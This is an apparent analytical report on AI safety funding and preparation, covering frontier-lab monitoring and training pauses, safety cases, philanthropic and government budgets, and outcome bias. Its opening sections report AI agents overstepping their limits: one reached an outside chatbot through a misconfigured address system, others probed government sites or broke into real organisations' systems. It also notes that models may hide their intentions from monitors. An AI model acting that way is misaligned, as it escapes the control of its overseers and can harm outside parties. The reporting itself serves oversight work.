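OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no sum for the pause. It estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models under observation. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* overstates this by describing it as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. If the models under observation used 30 per cent of the company's computing power, for instance, monitoring them would take another 6 per cent. The figure is also separate from the 20 per cent that OpenAI pledged to research in 2023. OpenAI said it would not pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers.

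The monitors examine a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, so the protection they provide depends partly on whether that reasoning reflects what the model is really doing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that it doesn't always. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in their written reasoning.

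On 20 September, an agent in a training task used a misconfigured address system to send questions to an outside chatbot. The new monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but according to 日本時事新聞 it took two and a half hours to stop the job. Under the August rules, staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

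OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. This was its second such pause in three months (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). The company said it would restart only once it was confident in "additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On 28 September OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

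OpenAI restarted frontier training without internet access. It has also built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, whatever program the researcher is running. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, adds that METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research announced several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system on 22 October, three weeks after the restart.

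The two training pauses together lasted less than a month. That was long enough for OpenAI to repair known weaknesses with its existing staff and tools, but recruiting a research team or developing a new method of control would have taken longer, so that kind of work has to start beforehand.

### Safety cases

On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also proposed a different rule, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. Ideally these would be safety cases like those used in aviation or nuclear power, which are comprehensive, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable.

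By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and another before public release. If the evidence is insufficient, the company may stop training or withhold the model. An internal advisory group can review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

An if-then commitment lets a company continue its work until a test shows a dangerous ability, so the work also continues if the test misses that ability. A safety case reverses the burden of proof by requiring the company to show that continuing is safe, so it should stop if it lacks the evidence. This suits a technology whose tests give unreliable warnings, but the company needs to know what a convincing argument would look like. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and admits that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft.

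In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) thinks nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies might end up doing the same dangerous work with the reviewers' approval. He also thinks that a review before deployment can come too late, because slowing development may take longer than expected.

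His first objection is a good reason not to rely on safety cases alone, but a weaker reason to do without them, because a company that has to write down its argument gives outsiders something to criticize. His second objection applies less to OpenAI's proposal than to the version he describes, since OpenAI wants the documents before training continues as well as before release.

### Promises under competition

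Critics doubt that companies will keep these commitments when doing so is expensive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but asks why an industry in that race should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. All three companies loosened their promises to stop or made them depend on rivals, which gives him some support.

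The three-policy example shows how reliable a triggered promise has to be. Suppose a company funds the pilot and promises to expand it after a warning, but keeps that promise with probability k. If it breaks the promise, it mounts the same rushed response as a company that waited, and a late danger causes a loss of 42 instead of 22. At the original probabilities, its expected loss is 6.4 − 1.6k, compared with 5.2 for waiting. On these invented figures, the pilot is the better choice only if k is above 75 per cent.

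Anthropic first responded to OpenAI's August pause by saying that its commitment to safe scaling had not changed and that its guardrails prevented the misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This was not very convincing, because Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Axios also observed that both companies were slowing some releases or offering models first to selected partners, but that neither was stopping.

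In September Amodei wrote that the events of the previous few months had convinced him that companies had to slow the improvement of their models, as well as invest in risk prevention, so that prevention could keep up. If he is right, safety work would fall behind even with a generous fixed share of compute, unless capability research slowed.

Anthropic also defends itself by pointing to its record. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term. But he says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. Counting examples can't settle the question,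 because outsiders rarely learn which profitable plans a company considered and dropped.

OpenAI did pause twice, although its framework allowed it to relax its requirements if rivals were less careful. The text of a policy therefore doesn't determine how cautiously a company will behave. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, evidently did not want to go much further alone. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that at a staff meeting in September Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, and that agreement might be difficult to reach.

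Law can make some of these promises harder to abandon. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any significant change to it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice. The company noted that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices beyond the legal requirements. OpenAI remains free to drop those additional practices.

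Anthropic adopted a simpler commitment in November. After training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve future ones. Amodei says this gives researchers more time to study each model first. The rule applies without a capability test, so nobody has to agree first that a model is dangerous, and outsiders could check a date more easily than a share of compute. In *Today's AI safety posts*, a software developer's commentary, Reece (2026) expects the rule to limit the runaway loop in which each model immediately improves the next. But Amodei calls the delay much shorter than the period of more than 60 days he discusses in the same essay.

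## What funders and governments have spent

Outside AI companies, a few wealthy donors have supplied most of the money for AI safety. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy, which distributed money for Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, added about $1.2 million to the first round of grants. It became the largest funder in the field and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

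### Why Open Philanthropy started early

Alexander Berger, who now runs Coefficient Giving, described the organisation's original reasoning as "a low probability, but a really big outcome" (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). This is the expected-value argument in its simplest form. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organisation, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more and argued that few other donors were paying attention.

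Nobody could say how much the early grants would reduce the danger. Berger writes in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the funding felt "highly speculative", and that the field had too few people and no clear strategy. Most of the money therefore went to training programmes and new research centres, which were free to explore different approaches. Ord had recommended much the same in 2014.

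Open Philanthropy also paid people to check its assumptions about AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes joining a team in 2019 that investigated whether AI would come soon, advance fast, matter greatly and turn out badly.

In a July 2026 debate, published by Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger compares this style of giving to venture capital, where perhaps 1 per cent of bets produce the whole portfolio's value. If 99 grants in 100 achieve nothing, the remaining one has to do enough good to justify the cost of all 100. So neither a long list of failures nor one famous success is much evidence of how well such a funder spends its money.

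In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI, then a non-profit, $30 million over three years, partly to gain influence over how the organisation developed. The grant is still controversial because critics think it helped speed up the AI race that safety funders now worry about.

### From $168 million to over $1 billion

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, gives the last three figures in this table.

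| Year | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---:|---|
| 2015 | $1.2 million | Open Philanthropy's part of the first Future of Life Institute grants |
| 2017 | $30 million | One grant to OpenAI, over three years |
| 2019 | $250,000 | First grant to a student-run training programme that became MATS |
| 2024 | $168 million | All commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field |
| 2025 | $351 million | The same categories |
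| 2026 | Over $1 billion (expected) | The same categories, with $352 million in August alone |

The annual totals count commitments, and grantees will spend some of the money in later years. Epoch AI, for example, will receive $68 million over three years. The totals leave out biosecurity, where Coefficient's grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. Technical safety research alone received $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, so accurate figures for the same funder can differ widely depending on which grants they include.

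Coefficient committed slightly more in August 2026 than in all of 2025. In March, Berger had warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because setting up new organisations takes a lot of staff time per dollar. He also said he had started each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow down.

The September statement gives two reasons for going faster. Many experts, including the head of the AI programme, now think transformative AI may arrive within a few years. Coefficient also expects other donors to give much more money and wants organisations to be ready for it. It argues that "resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years" because organisations need time to hire and plan.

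Coefficient has cut the number of people who check each grant so that it can spend faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, and did so 12 days after the first conversation. Moving this quickly makes sense if delay is the larger danger, but a hasty grant can occupy scarce researchers for years. Coefficient says it still puts impact ahead of spending money and will keep rejecting many good proposals.

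Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a non-profit that was about a month old when it announced the money in July 2026, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Under the terms described in Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it will get $108 million in any case and up to $52 million more depending on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. This resembles the pilot in the three-policy example, except that the grantee's growth, rather than a warning of danger, triggers the expansion.

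Resolution wants to automate part of the theoretical work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It says AI systems have only recently become good enough to help with this. If so, the same grant would have achieved much less five years ago. Gan found that waiting could be worthwhile under this condition.

Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025 and is on course to direct roughly $350 million in 2026. Including the OpenAI Foundation and several smaller funds, philanthropic spending could reach about $1.8 billion this year, though this rough total double-counts some money and includes some work on other risks. That is less than 0.01 per cent of American GDP. In most of Jones's simulations, the optimal share was at least 1 per cent, and the average across all runs was 8.1 per cent.

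### What the largest pledges cover

The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion in October 2026, according to Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026). Its $25 billion commitment covers curing diseases as well as "AI resilience". In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba describes the resilience programme's four parts: preventing engineered pandemics, defending critical computer systems, keeping AI models under human control, and studying AI's effects on young people. When he wrote, the programme was finalising its first grants, worth more than $130 million, and the foundation expected to spend over $1 billion across all its programmes in the following year.

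Anthropic's pledges are even larger. The next table shows their value based on the company's $1.5 trillion valuation when it went public in November.

| Pledge | Approximate value | Can the donor back out? |
|---|---:|---|
| Public Benefit Fund, 5% of shares | $75 billion | Stockholders had to approve the first 5%; any later additions are up to the board |
| Seven founders, 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Yes, the pledges are voluntary and revocable |
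| Employees' donations and company matching | $100 billion | Not once a charity or donor-advised fund has the shares |

The value of the founders' pledge comes from Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, used an earlier share price. She found in the company's stock market filing that the founders can revoke their pledges and that the timing and recipients are uncertain. The employee figure is estimated by subtraction. Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that about 20 per cent of the company's shares would go to the public good, and the other two pledges account for about 13 per cent, leaving about 7 per cent for employees.

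None of the money in Anthropic's new fund is reserved for safety. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that Anthropic keeps safety research in-house because the work also has commercial value. Its example of what the fund is for is help for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so its shares have not gone to an independent charity.

### Government budgets

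Britain made the first large public commitment in 2023, when it gave £100 million to a taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. The United States gave its own institute $10 million in 2024, and Canada promised C$50 million over five years.

In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for its institute. The same package includes £165 million to protect against biological threats and £130 million for two cybersecurity programmes (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The announcement followed security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The cybersecurity money is therefore mostly a response to a demonstrated risk, while the institute was first funded before any such incident.

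The institute (UK AISI) also pays for outside research. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million, and later raised the total to £27 million and announced the first 60 grants. Some of the money comes from industry, including $7.5 million that OpenAI announced in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

Berger told Smith that government institutes have struggled to keep their staff. He thinks philanthropy can build technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators can later hire the people it trains. So far, some people have moved the other way. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, was chief scientist at the British institute, and Resolution recruited several others from the institute's alignment team. They may achieve more with a larger budget, but the $160 million in new funding pays partly for researchers who were already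 in the field.

### Giving now or later

A donor who isn't sure what to fund can invest the money and give it away later. The economist Philip Trammell, a leading defender of patient philanthropy, argues that investors earn a return for waiting because most people prefer to have money sooner. A donor who cares equally about people in every period can use that return to help more of them. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790 and asked the cities to keep part of it invested for 200 years. By the end of that period, the funds held several million dollars.

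In AI safety, the return has to make up for two possible losses. The money may arrive too late, and a dollar may achieve less once other donors have paid for the best projects. Waiting is better if

growth of the investment × chance of arriving in time × (later value of a dollar ÷ its value now)

is greater than 1. At 7 per cent a year, an investment grows by 40 per cent in five years. Ord thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive in that time. If the money would then be useless, the first two terms give 1.40 × 0.8 = 1.12. Waiting is better only if a dollar of safety spending will still achieve at least 89 per cent of what it achieves today.

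A dollar given later probably won't do more good than a dollar given now. If doubling the field's budget halves the value of an extra dollar, budget growth of more than 12 per cent over five years would be enough to favour giving now. Coefficient's commitments alone have grown about sixfold in two years.

Berger and Rob Reich, a political theorist who debated him for Asterisk, disagree about how quickly the new donors will give. Berger estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and donors connected to Anthropic may hold about $400 billion for philanthropy, and he thinks it plausible that they will give away 10 per cent a year, or $40 billion. Reich replies that wealthy donors have usually given away only 1 to 1.5 per cent a year, which would be $4 billion to $6 billion. If a tenth of the new money went to AI safety, the field's budget would rise from $1.8 billion to $2.2 billion using Reich's lowest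 figure, or to $5.8 billion using Berger's. Both increases are larger than 12 per cent, so a donor with ordinary investments should give now on either estimate.

The answer is less clear for someone who owns shares in an AI company. If the shares tripled in five years, the first two terms would come to 2.4. Waiting would then be better if the field's budget grew only to $2.2 billion, but worse if it grew to $5.8 billion. If many shareholders waited for this reason, they would make Reich's lower estimate more likely. They would also be betting a charitable budget on one volatile company.

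Reich wants new donors to give quickly. He warns that financial advisers will steer them towards donor-advised funds, which give an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money to charities. Berger is less worried, because he believes these accounts pay out about 20 per cent a year on average. Reich adds that people who expect AI to bring material abundance within 10 or 20 years should see little reason to save, because charities may have fewer needs to meet by then.

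Coefficient is acting on the expectation that later dollars will achieve less. In 2026 it halved the standard for its global health grants, from 2,000 to 1,000 times the value of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In July it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion because it expected such work to have much more money later. Its AI grants have no comparable measure of lives saved or income gained, so outsiders can't check how far the standard for them has fallen. In an account for Stanford PACS, a university centre on philanthropy, Tuna writes that she and Moskovitz are approaching the rate at which they will spend down their fortune.

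### A shortage of people

Donors can give money much faster than organisations can use it well. Coefficient Giving says that its own staff time is the main limit on its impact, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

Some of the new money will go on higher pay. Coefficient Giving competes for staff with AI companies that could pay them millions of dollars a year, and it expects to help the groups it funds raise salaries. Resolution pays well above what non-profits and universities usually do, though less than the leading AI companies once company shares are counted. Higher salaries can expand the independent field by drawing people out of those companies, but if they mainly move people between safety organisations, they raise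 the field's budget with little change in its output.

Founding new organisations relieves the shortage more slowly. Berger finds that a new organisation needs far more of a grantmaker's time per dollar at first but can use more money later. Coefficient's Project Tailwind now looks for people who could start ambitious safety organisations, especially among the staff of AI companies. A funder who expects a windfall in 2027 has to find these founders before then, because an organisation that starts after the money arrives may need a year or two before it can spend a large grant.

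### Whether early grants built the capacity

The best evidence that early grants helped comes from the training programme ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS). When Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 in 2019, MATS was a side project for a few students, with no permanent full-time staff. Its first group had five fellows. It now trains several groups a year, each of around 100 people. By its own count, over 80 per cent of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security, some of them at leading companies and government institutes. Berger, who cites this figure, discloses that his wife works at MATS.

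OpenAI asked two organisations to analyse the Hugging Face break-in. One was Redwood Research, which Coefficient helped to start. Coefficient has since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. If donors had waited until after July 2026 to fund independent investigators, nobody could have trained a team in time. Berger told Smith that this kind of expertise "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

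Technical safety grantmaking also more than tripled in 2025, with more than 200 grants. By then, Coefficient Giving thought the field had enough useful research directions and mainly lacked money and talent. It could not have found that many recipients in 2015. But finding recipients doesn't prove that their work reduces the danger. Berger also admits that the technical team had a slow start, so some of these groups could perhaps have used the money sooner.

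These examples also come from a funder describing its own successes. To measure the effect of its grants, researchers would need to compare the groups it funded with similar groups it turned down, and estimate how many people would have joined the field anyway after ChatGPT made AI famous in 2022. Nobody seems to have done this. The evidence supports the narrower claim that early grants paid to train some of the people and start some of the organisations that later funders relied on.

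### Money that depends on AI companies

The new wealth comes from the success of AI companies, so it may arrive too late to be most useful for safety work. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. At the current rate, AI time horizons will roughly triple in the six months after the company's November share sale. People hired with that money would then need more time to become useful.

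This dependence has one advantage, which is that it allows what the economist Brigitte Roth Tran calls mission hedging. A charity can invest in the companies that cause the problem it works on, so that it has more money when the problem grows. AI shares will probably be worth more if AI advances quickly, when safety work is most urgent, and if AI stalls, the charity loses money that it needs less. The hedge can fail if cheaper rivals take the companies' customers while AI keeps improving, because the shares would then fall as the danger grew. The hedge also provides only money, so a fund that holds AI shares for later still has to pay for training and new organisations today.

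Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, raises a different objection, that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Investigators may hesitate to publish a damaging result if it could shrink the fortune that funds their work. The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest case, since it holds most of its wealth in OpenAI stock and appoints the company's board.

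Berger replies to such worries that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Most of the money it has given away comes from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. He was also an early investor in Anthropic, but he and Tuna moved that stake to a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. This removes one motive for protecting the company, although the non-profit will still have more to give if Anthropic does well. Some staff have also gone on to work at Anthropic. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024 and joined Anthropic in 2025. Carlsmith moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic later that year.

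The groups that receive the money can cite their work. Redwood, for example, helped find new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in October 2026. That is good evidence that it will criticise OpenAI, but an equally damaging report on Anthropic would be a harder test.

Having several funders helps if their money comes from different sources. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the research group FAR.AI secured that sum in 2025 from supporters that included Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The group could lose one of them without closing. But two of these funders have ties to AI companies through their donors. Schmidt Sciences gives away the fortune of a former head of Google, and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was another early investor in Anthropic.

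Public money is less exposed to the companies' share prices, but governments also accept the companies' help. Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI and Anthropic models. The credits make the laboratory's work cheaper, but they can't pay for other companies' models or scientists' salaries. Large cash grants that run for several years would protect independence better, especially if donors sold their AI shares first, because investigators with secure salaries have less to fear from publishing results that lower a company's share price.

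## What it means for preparation to be premature or too late

If none of the dangers these funders fear has appeared by 2040, many people will call the spending premature. They could mean any of three things:

1. The danger never came, so nobody needed the protection.
2. The danger came, but the work had been done too soon to be useful, or had lost its value by then.
3. On what the funder knew at the time, it would have been better to wait.

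Only the third sense shows a mistake in the decision. In 1995 about 200,000 people in the Netherlands left their homes because dykes might fail, but the dykes held. *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015), a study of when aid agencies should act on weather forecasts, mentions this case. The evacuation was premature in the first sense, but it was a mistake only if the risk was too small to justify it.

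The second sense also describes a result. A study of one model design is of little use if developers have abandoned that design by the time the danger arrives, but the funder may have been unable to know which designs would last. What a funder "knew" should include what it could easily have found out, since otherwise a funder could excuse a poor decision by having failed to investigate.

### Too late for what?

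A preparation comes too late if it takes longer than the time remaining. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues apply this rule to floods and rule out any action that people can't complete before the water arrives. A short-term forecast doesn't leave enough time to build a drainage canal, but a seasonal forecast leaves time to clear existing ones. A safety funder could likewise be too late to build a new research field but still have time to write an emergency plan.

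Protection can come too late even when the funder made a reasonable decision. In the three-policy example, the pilot has the lowest expected loss at the original probabilities. If the unlikely early danger then occurs, a funder who chose the pilot loses 62, compared with 40 under the full programme.

A decision is too late if the funder had good reason to start sooner. Donors had 11 months of warnings before the 2011 famine in southern Somalia, yet the main aid appeal was only 47 per cent funded during several months of urgent warnings. If a funder delays like this and by luck never faces the danger, nobody is likely to investigate.

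### Outcome bias

People tend to think worse of a decision when it turns out badly, even if they know everything the decision maker knew. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Baron and Hershey tested it in five experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988).

| Participants | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Medical decisions, from −3 to 3 | 0.7 points higher after a success |
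| 41 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0 points higher after a success |
| 40 | Choices between gambles, from −30 to 30 | 9.9 points higher after a win, and 5.0 points higher if the rejected option would have paid less |
| 29 | Medical decisions, from −30 to 30, and the doctor's future competence, from 0 to 100 | 2.9 and 3.4 points higher after a success |
| 111 | Whether to let a fellow student choose for them in a card game | After wins, 18 became more willing and 1 less; after losses, 5 became more willing and 20 less |

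In one case, a man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8 per cent of patients. In the first experiment, participants rated his doctor's decision to operate 0.85 on average if he survived and −0.05 if he died. When the researchers asked eight of them afterwards whether outcomes should count, seven said no, although outcomes had biased their ratings too.

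In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Only 44 participants said outcomes should not count, and they showed the bias too.

Besides outcome bias, a preference for precautions can distort people's judgments. In the second experiment, a doctor could order a cancer test that was not worth doing, because even a positive result would not have justified treatment. Participants rated ordering the test at 16.8 if the patient turned out to be healthy and 11.2 if she had cancer. They rated skipping it at −1.0 and −9.3, respectively. They therefore preferred the useless test to the correct decision to skip it, whether or not the patient had cancer. A safety funder could benefit from the same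 preference, at least while the danger is on people's minds.

Outcomes can still be useful evidence. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result may reveal something about what the decision maker knew. If an AI company's private tests supposedly showed no danger and a disaster follows, investigators have good reason to examine those tests. Outcomes also help people correct their probability estimates over a series of similar decisions.

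### One in seven

Outcome bias matters for safety spending because a justified preparation may well go unused. Suppose that the only possible states are no danger and an early danger with probability p, and that the funder must choose between waiting and the full programme. The expected losses are:

- Wait: 100p
- Full programme: 10(1 − p) + 40p = 10 + 30p

The full programme is better than waiting if p, the probability of the danger, is greater than 10/70, or one in seven. At that threshold, the danger does not arise in six out of seven cases where the programme is justified. If the funder can also choose the pilot, the pilot is better than waiting when p is greater than one in 20, and at that threshold 19 out of 20 justified pilots go unused.

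The threshold probability for acting is the cost of acting divided by the harm that acting would prevent. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues use essentially the same rule for floods. In one British trial, flooding followed 9 of 36 rainfall advisories. Acting on every advisory would have been in vain three times out of four, but still worthwhile if the action prevented losses of more than four times its cost each time a flood came.

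British emergency responders wanted much more certainty, saying they could do nothing beyond raising awareness if fewer than 70 per cent of warnings proved correct. Under the cost rule, that threshold suits an action that prevents losses of only about 1.4 times its cost. The responders may be this cautious partly because people blame whoever acts on a false alarm.

### When prevention works

Successful prevention can look just like a false alarm. Suppose the full programme has a 70 per cent chance of stopping an early danger completely, and otherwise does nothing. On average, it prevents the same 70 units of harm as before. If 700 funders each run one at the one-in-seven threshold, we would expect:

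- 600 programmes to meet no danger
- 70 to stop a danger completely
- 30 to fail

Outsiders would see 670 programmes followed by nothing and 30 followed by disaster. The spending would look useless, although it had prevented 7,000 units of harm, as much as it cost. But a funder who claimed every quiet result as a success would usually be wrong, because the programme would have prevented a disaster in only about one in ten of those cases.

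Politicians get little credit for prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparedness, even though a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. One possible reason is that voters can't see how much worse a disaster would have been. Another is that most relief was direct payments, which people may prefer to public projects.

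The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 study that found more public support for preparedness than earlier research had. If that study is right, politicians may be neglecting preparedness partly because they misjudge their voters.

Healy and Malhotra could estimate the benefit of preparedness because they had data on more than 3,000 counties, but nobody can compare thousands of worlds with different AI safety budgets. The best substitute is evidence of dangers that safeguards stopped, such as an attack that a filter blocked or an escape attempt that a monitor caught. This evidence is stronger if a test without the safeguard shows that the attempt would have succeeded.

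### Forecasts recorded at the time

To judge whether a decision was a mistake, reviewers need to know what the funder believed when making it. Baron and Hershey recommend re-analysing bad outcomes from the decision maker's viewpoint at the time. This requires a dated record of how likely the danger seemed, when it might arrive, how much the funder expected the programme to help and what else the money could have bought.

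Memory is a poor substitute. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people who knew how a story ended overestimated how likely that ending had seemed to people who didn't. Reviewers could avoid this bias by judging the file without learning the outcome, but that would be impossible after a famous disaster.

Public forecasts can show whether a funder's beliefs were unusual. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts that 169 people made in 2022, including subject experts and "superforecasters" with proven records. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants, especially the superforecasters, had underestimated AI progress. A funder who relied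 on these forecasts in 2022 may have started too late without being unreasonable.

This test can fail if the funder chose its forecasts to support a decision it had already made. Predicting AI test scores well for three years is also weak evidence that a forecaster is right about a catastrophe decades away.

### Whether anyone used the capacity

A second test is whether the people, tools and findings proved useful later. Reviewers need to know who used them and how long it would have taken to replace them. In 2008, for example, a Red Cross office in West Africa bought supplies early because of a seasonal forecast. When floods came, the supplies were available in about 2 days instead of 40.

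This test is best at detecting work that was premature in the second sense. If the danger came and nobody used the research, either the research had lost its value or the people who needed it didn't know about it. The test is much less informative if no danger came, because unused protection may still have been good insurance. Evidence of use can also mislead, since an organisation may use a team only because it already has one, or because the funder's grant discouraged someone else from building a better one.

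### What a year's delay would have changed

A programme can be worth funding later but not now, so reviewers also have to compare starting now with starting a year later. If a programme takes four years, a one-year delay leaves people unprotected in the fifth year. The main expected harm from the delay is the chance that the danger arrives in that year multiplied by the harm the programme would have prevented.

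Suppose the full programme costs 10 units and would prevent 70 units of harm if the danger arrived. If there is a 10 per cent chance of learning within a year that the programme is unnecessary, waiting a year would save 1 unit on average. Starting at once is better if the chance of the danger arriving during that year is above 1/70, or about 1.4 per cent.

When a danger has a 30 per cent chance of ever arriving, whether to prepare now or wait depends on how that chance is spread over time. If it is spread evenly over 30 years, a year's delay loses 0.7 units and waiting is better. If it is spread evenly over ten years, a year's delay loses 2.1 units and the funder should start now. The full programme is worth its cost in both cases, but starting it immediately would be premature in the first.

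The test depends on a forecast for a single year, which is harder to make than a forecast for a whole decade. It also treats the programme as useless until it is finished. If unfinished work gives some protection, a delay weakens protection in earlier years too, and reviewers need a forecast for each of those years. A funder who repeats the calculation every year without updating the forecast could keep postponing the work until it is too late.

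### Side effects

Early spending can do harm if the danger never comes. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues add a penalty for acting in vain, which includes damage to the organisation's reputation. If a false alarm does another 5 units of damage to the credibility of the funder in the example, the threshold for the full programme rises from one in seven to one in five.

How people announce a warning affects how much credibility they lose if it proves wrong. Farmers in southern Africa planted less because of a drought forecast linked to the 1998 El Niño. The drought didn't come, and the backlash showed that many people had mistaken a higher chance of low rainfall for a firm prediction. Safety advocates who state a probability may lose less credibility than those who name a date.

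Safety work may also speed up AI progress and so make the danger more likely. If the chance of an early danger is 20 per cent, the full programme does more harm than good only if it raises that chance above 33 per cent. If the chance is one in seven, the programme only just breaks even, so any increase would make it do more harm than good.

To apply this test, reviewers need to know what would have happened otherwise, such as whether developers had already planned to use the same technique, and this is often impossible to establish. Critics of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI can point to the race that followed, but OpenAI might have found the money elsewhere. Also, a harmful side effect shows that the decision was a mistake only if the funder could have foreseen it.

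### The record across many decisions

A long series of decisions can show whether a funder's probabilities were about right. If the funder gave each of 100 dangers a one in seven chance, about 14 should have occurred. Aid agencies are starting to build such a record. *Future Fit* (Stephens, Young and colleagues, 2026) reports that programmes that act on forecasts now operate in 45 countries. Cautious studies find benefits of $1.30 to $3 for each dollar spent, and others find $7 or more.

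Even a good record can become an unreliable guide if conditions change. Stephens and colleagues reviewed 40 published plans and found that only 18 per cent assessed or allowed for future changes in the hazards. AI is probably changing faster than floods are, so success with today's models may not carry over to stronger ones.

Safety funders also have far fewer cases to learn from. If ten separate dangers each had a one in seven chance of arriving, there would be a 21 per cent chance that none did. With 20 dangers, that chance would fall to about 5 per cent, so if none arrived, the funder would have good reason to think its estimates were too high. These figures assume the dangers are independent, but a general slowdown in AI progress could keep all of them from arriving, and the funder might then learn little more from 20 cases than from one.

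## Past preparations that came early, late or on time

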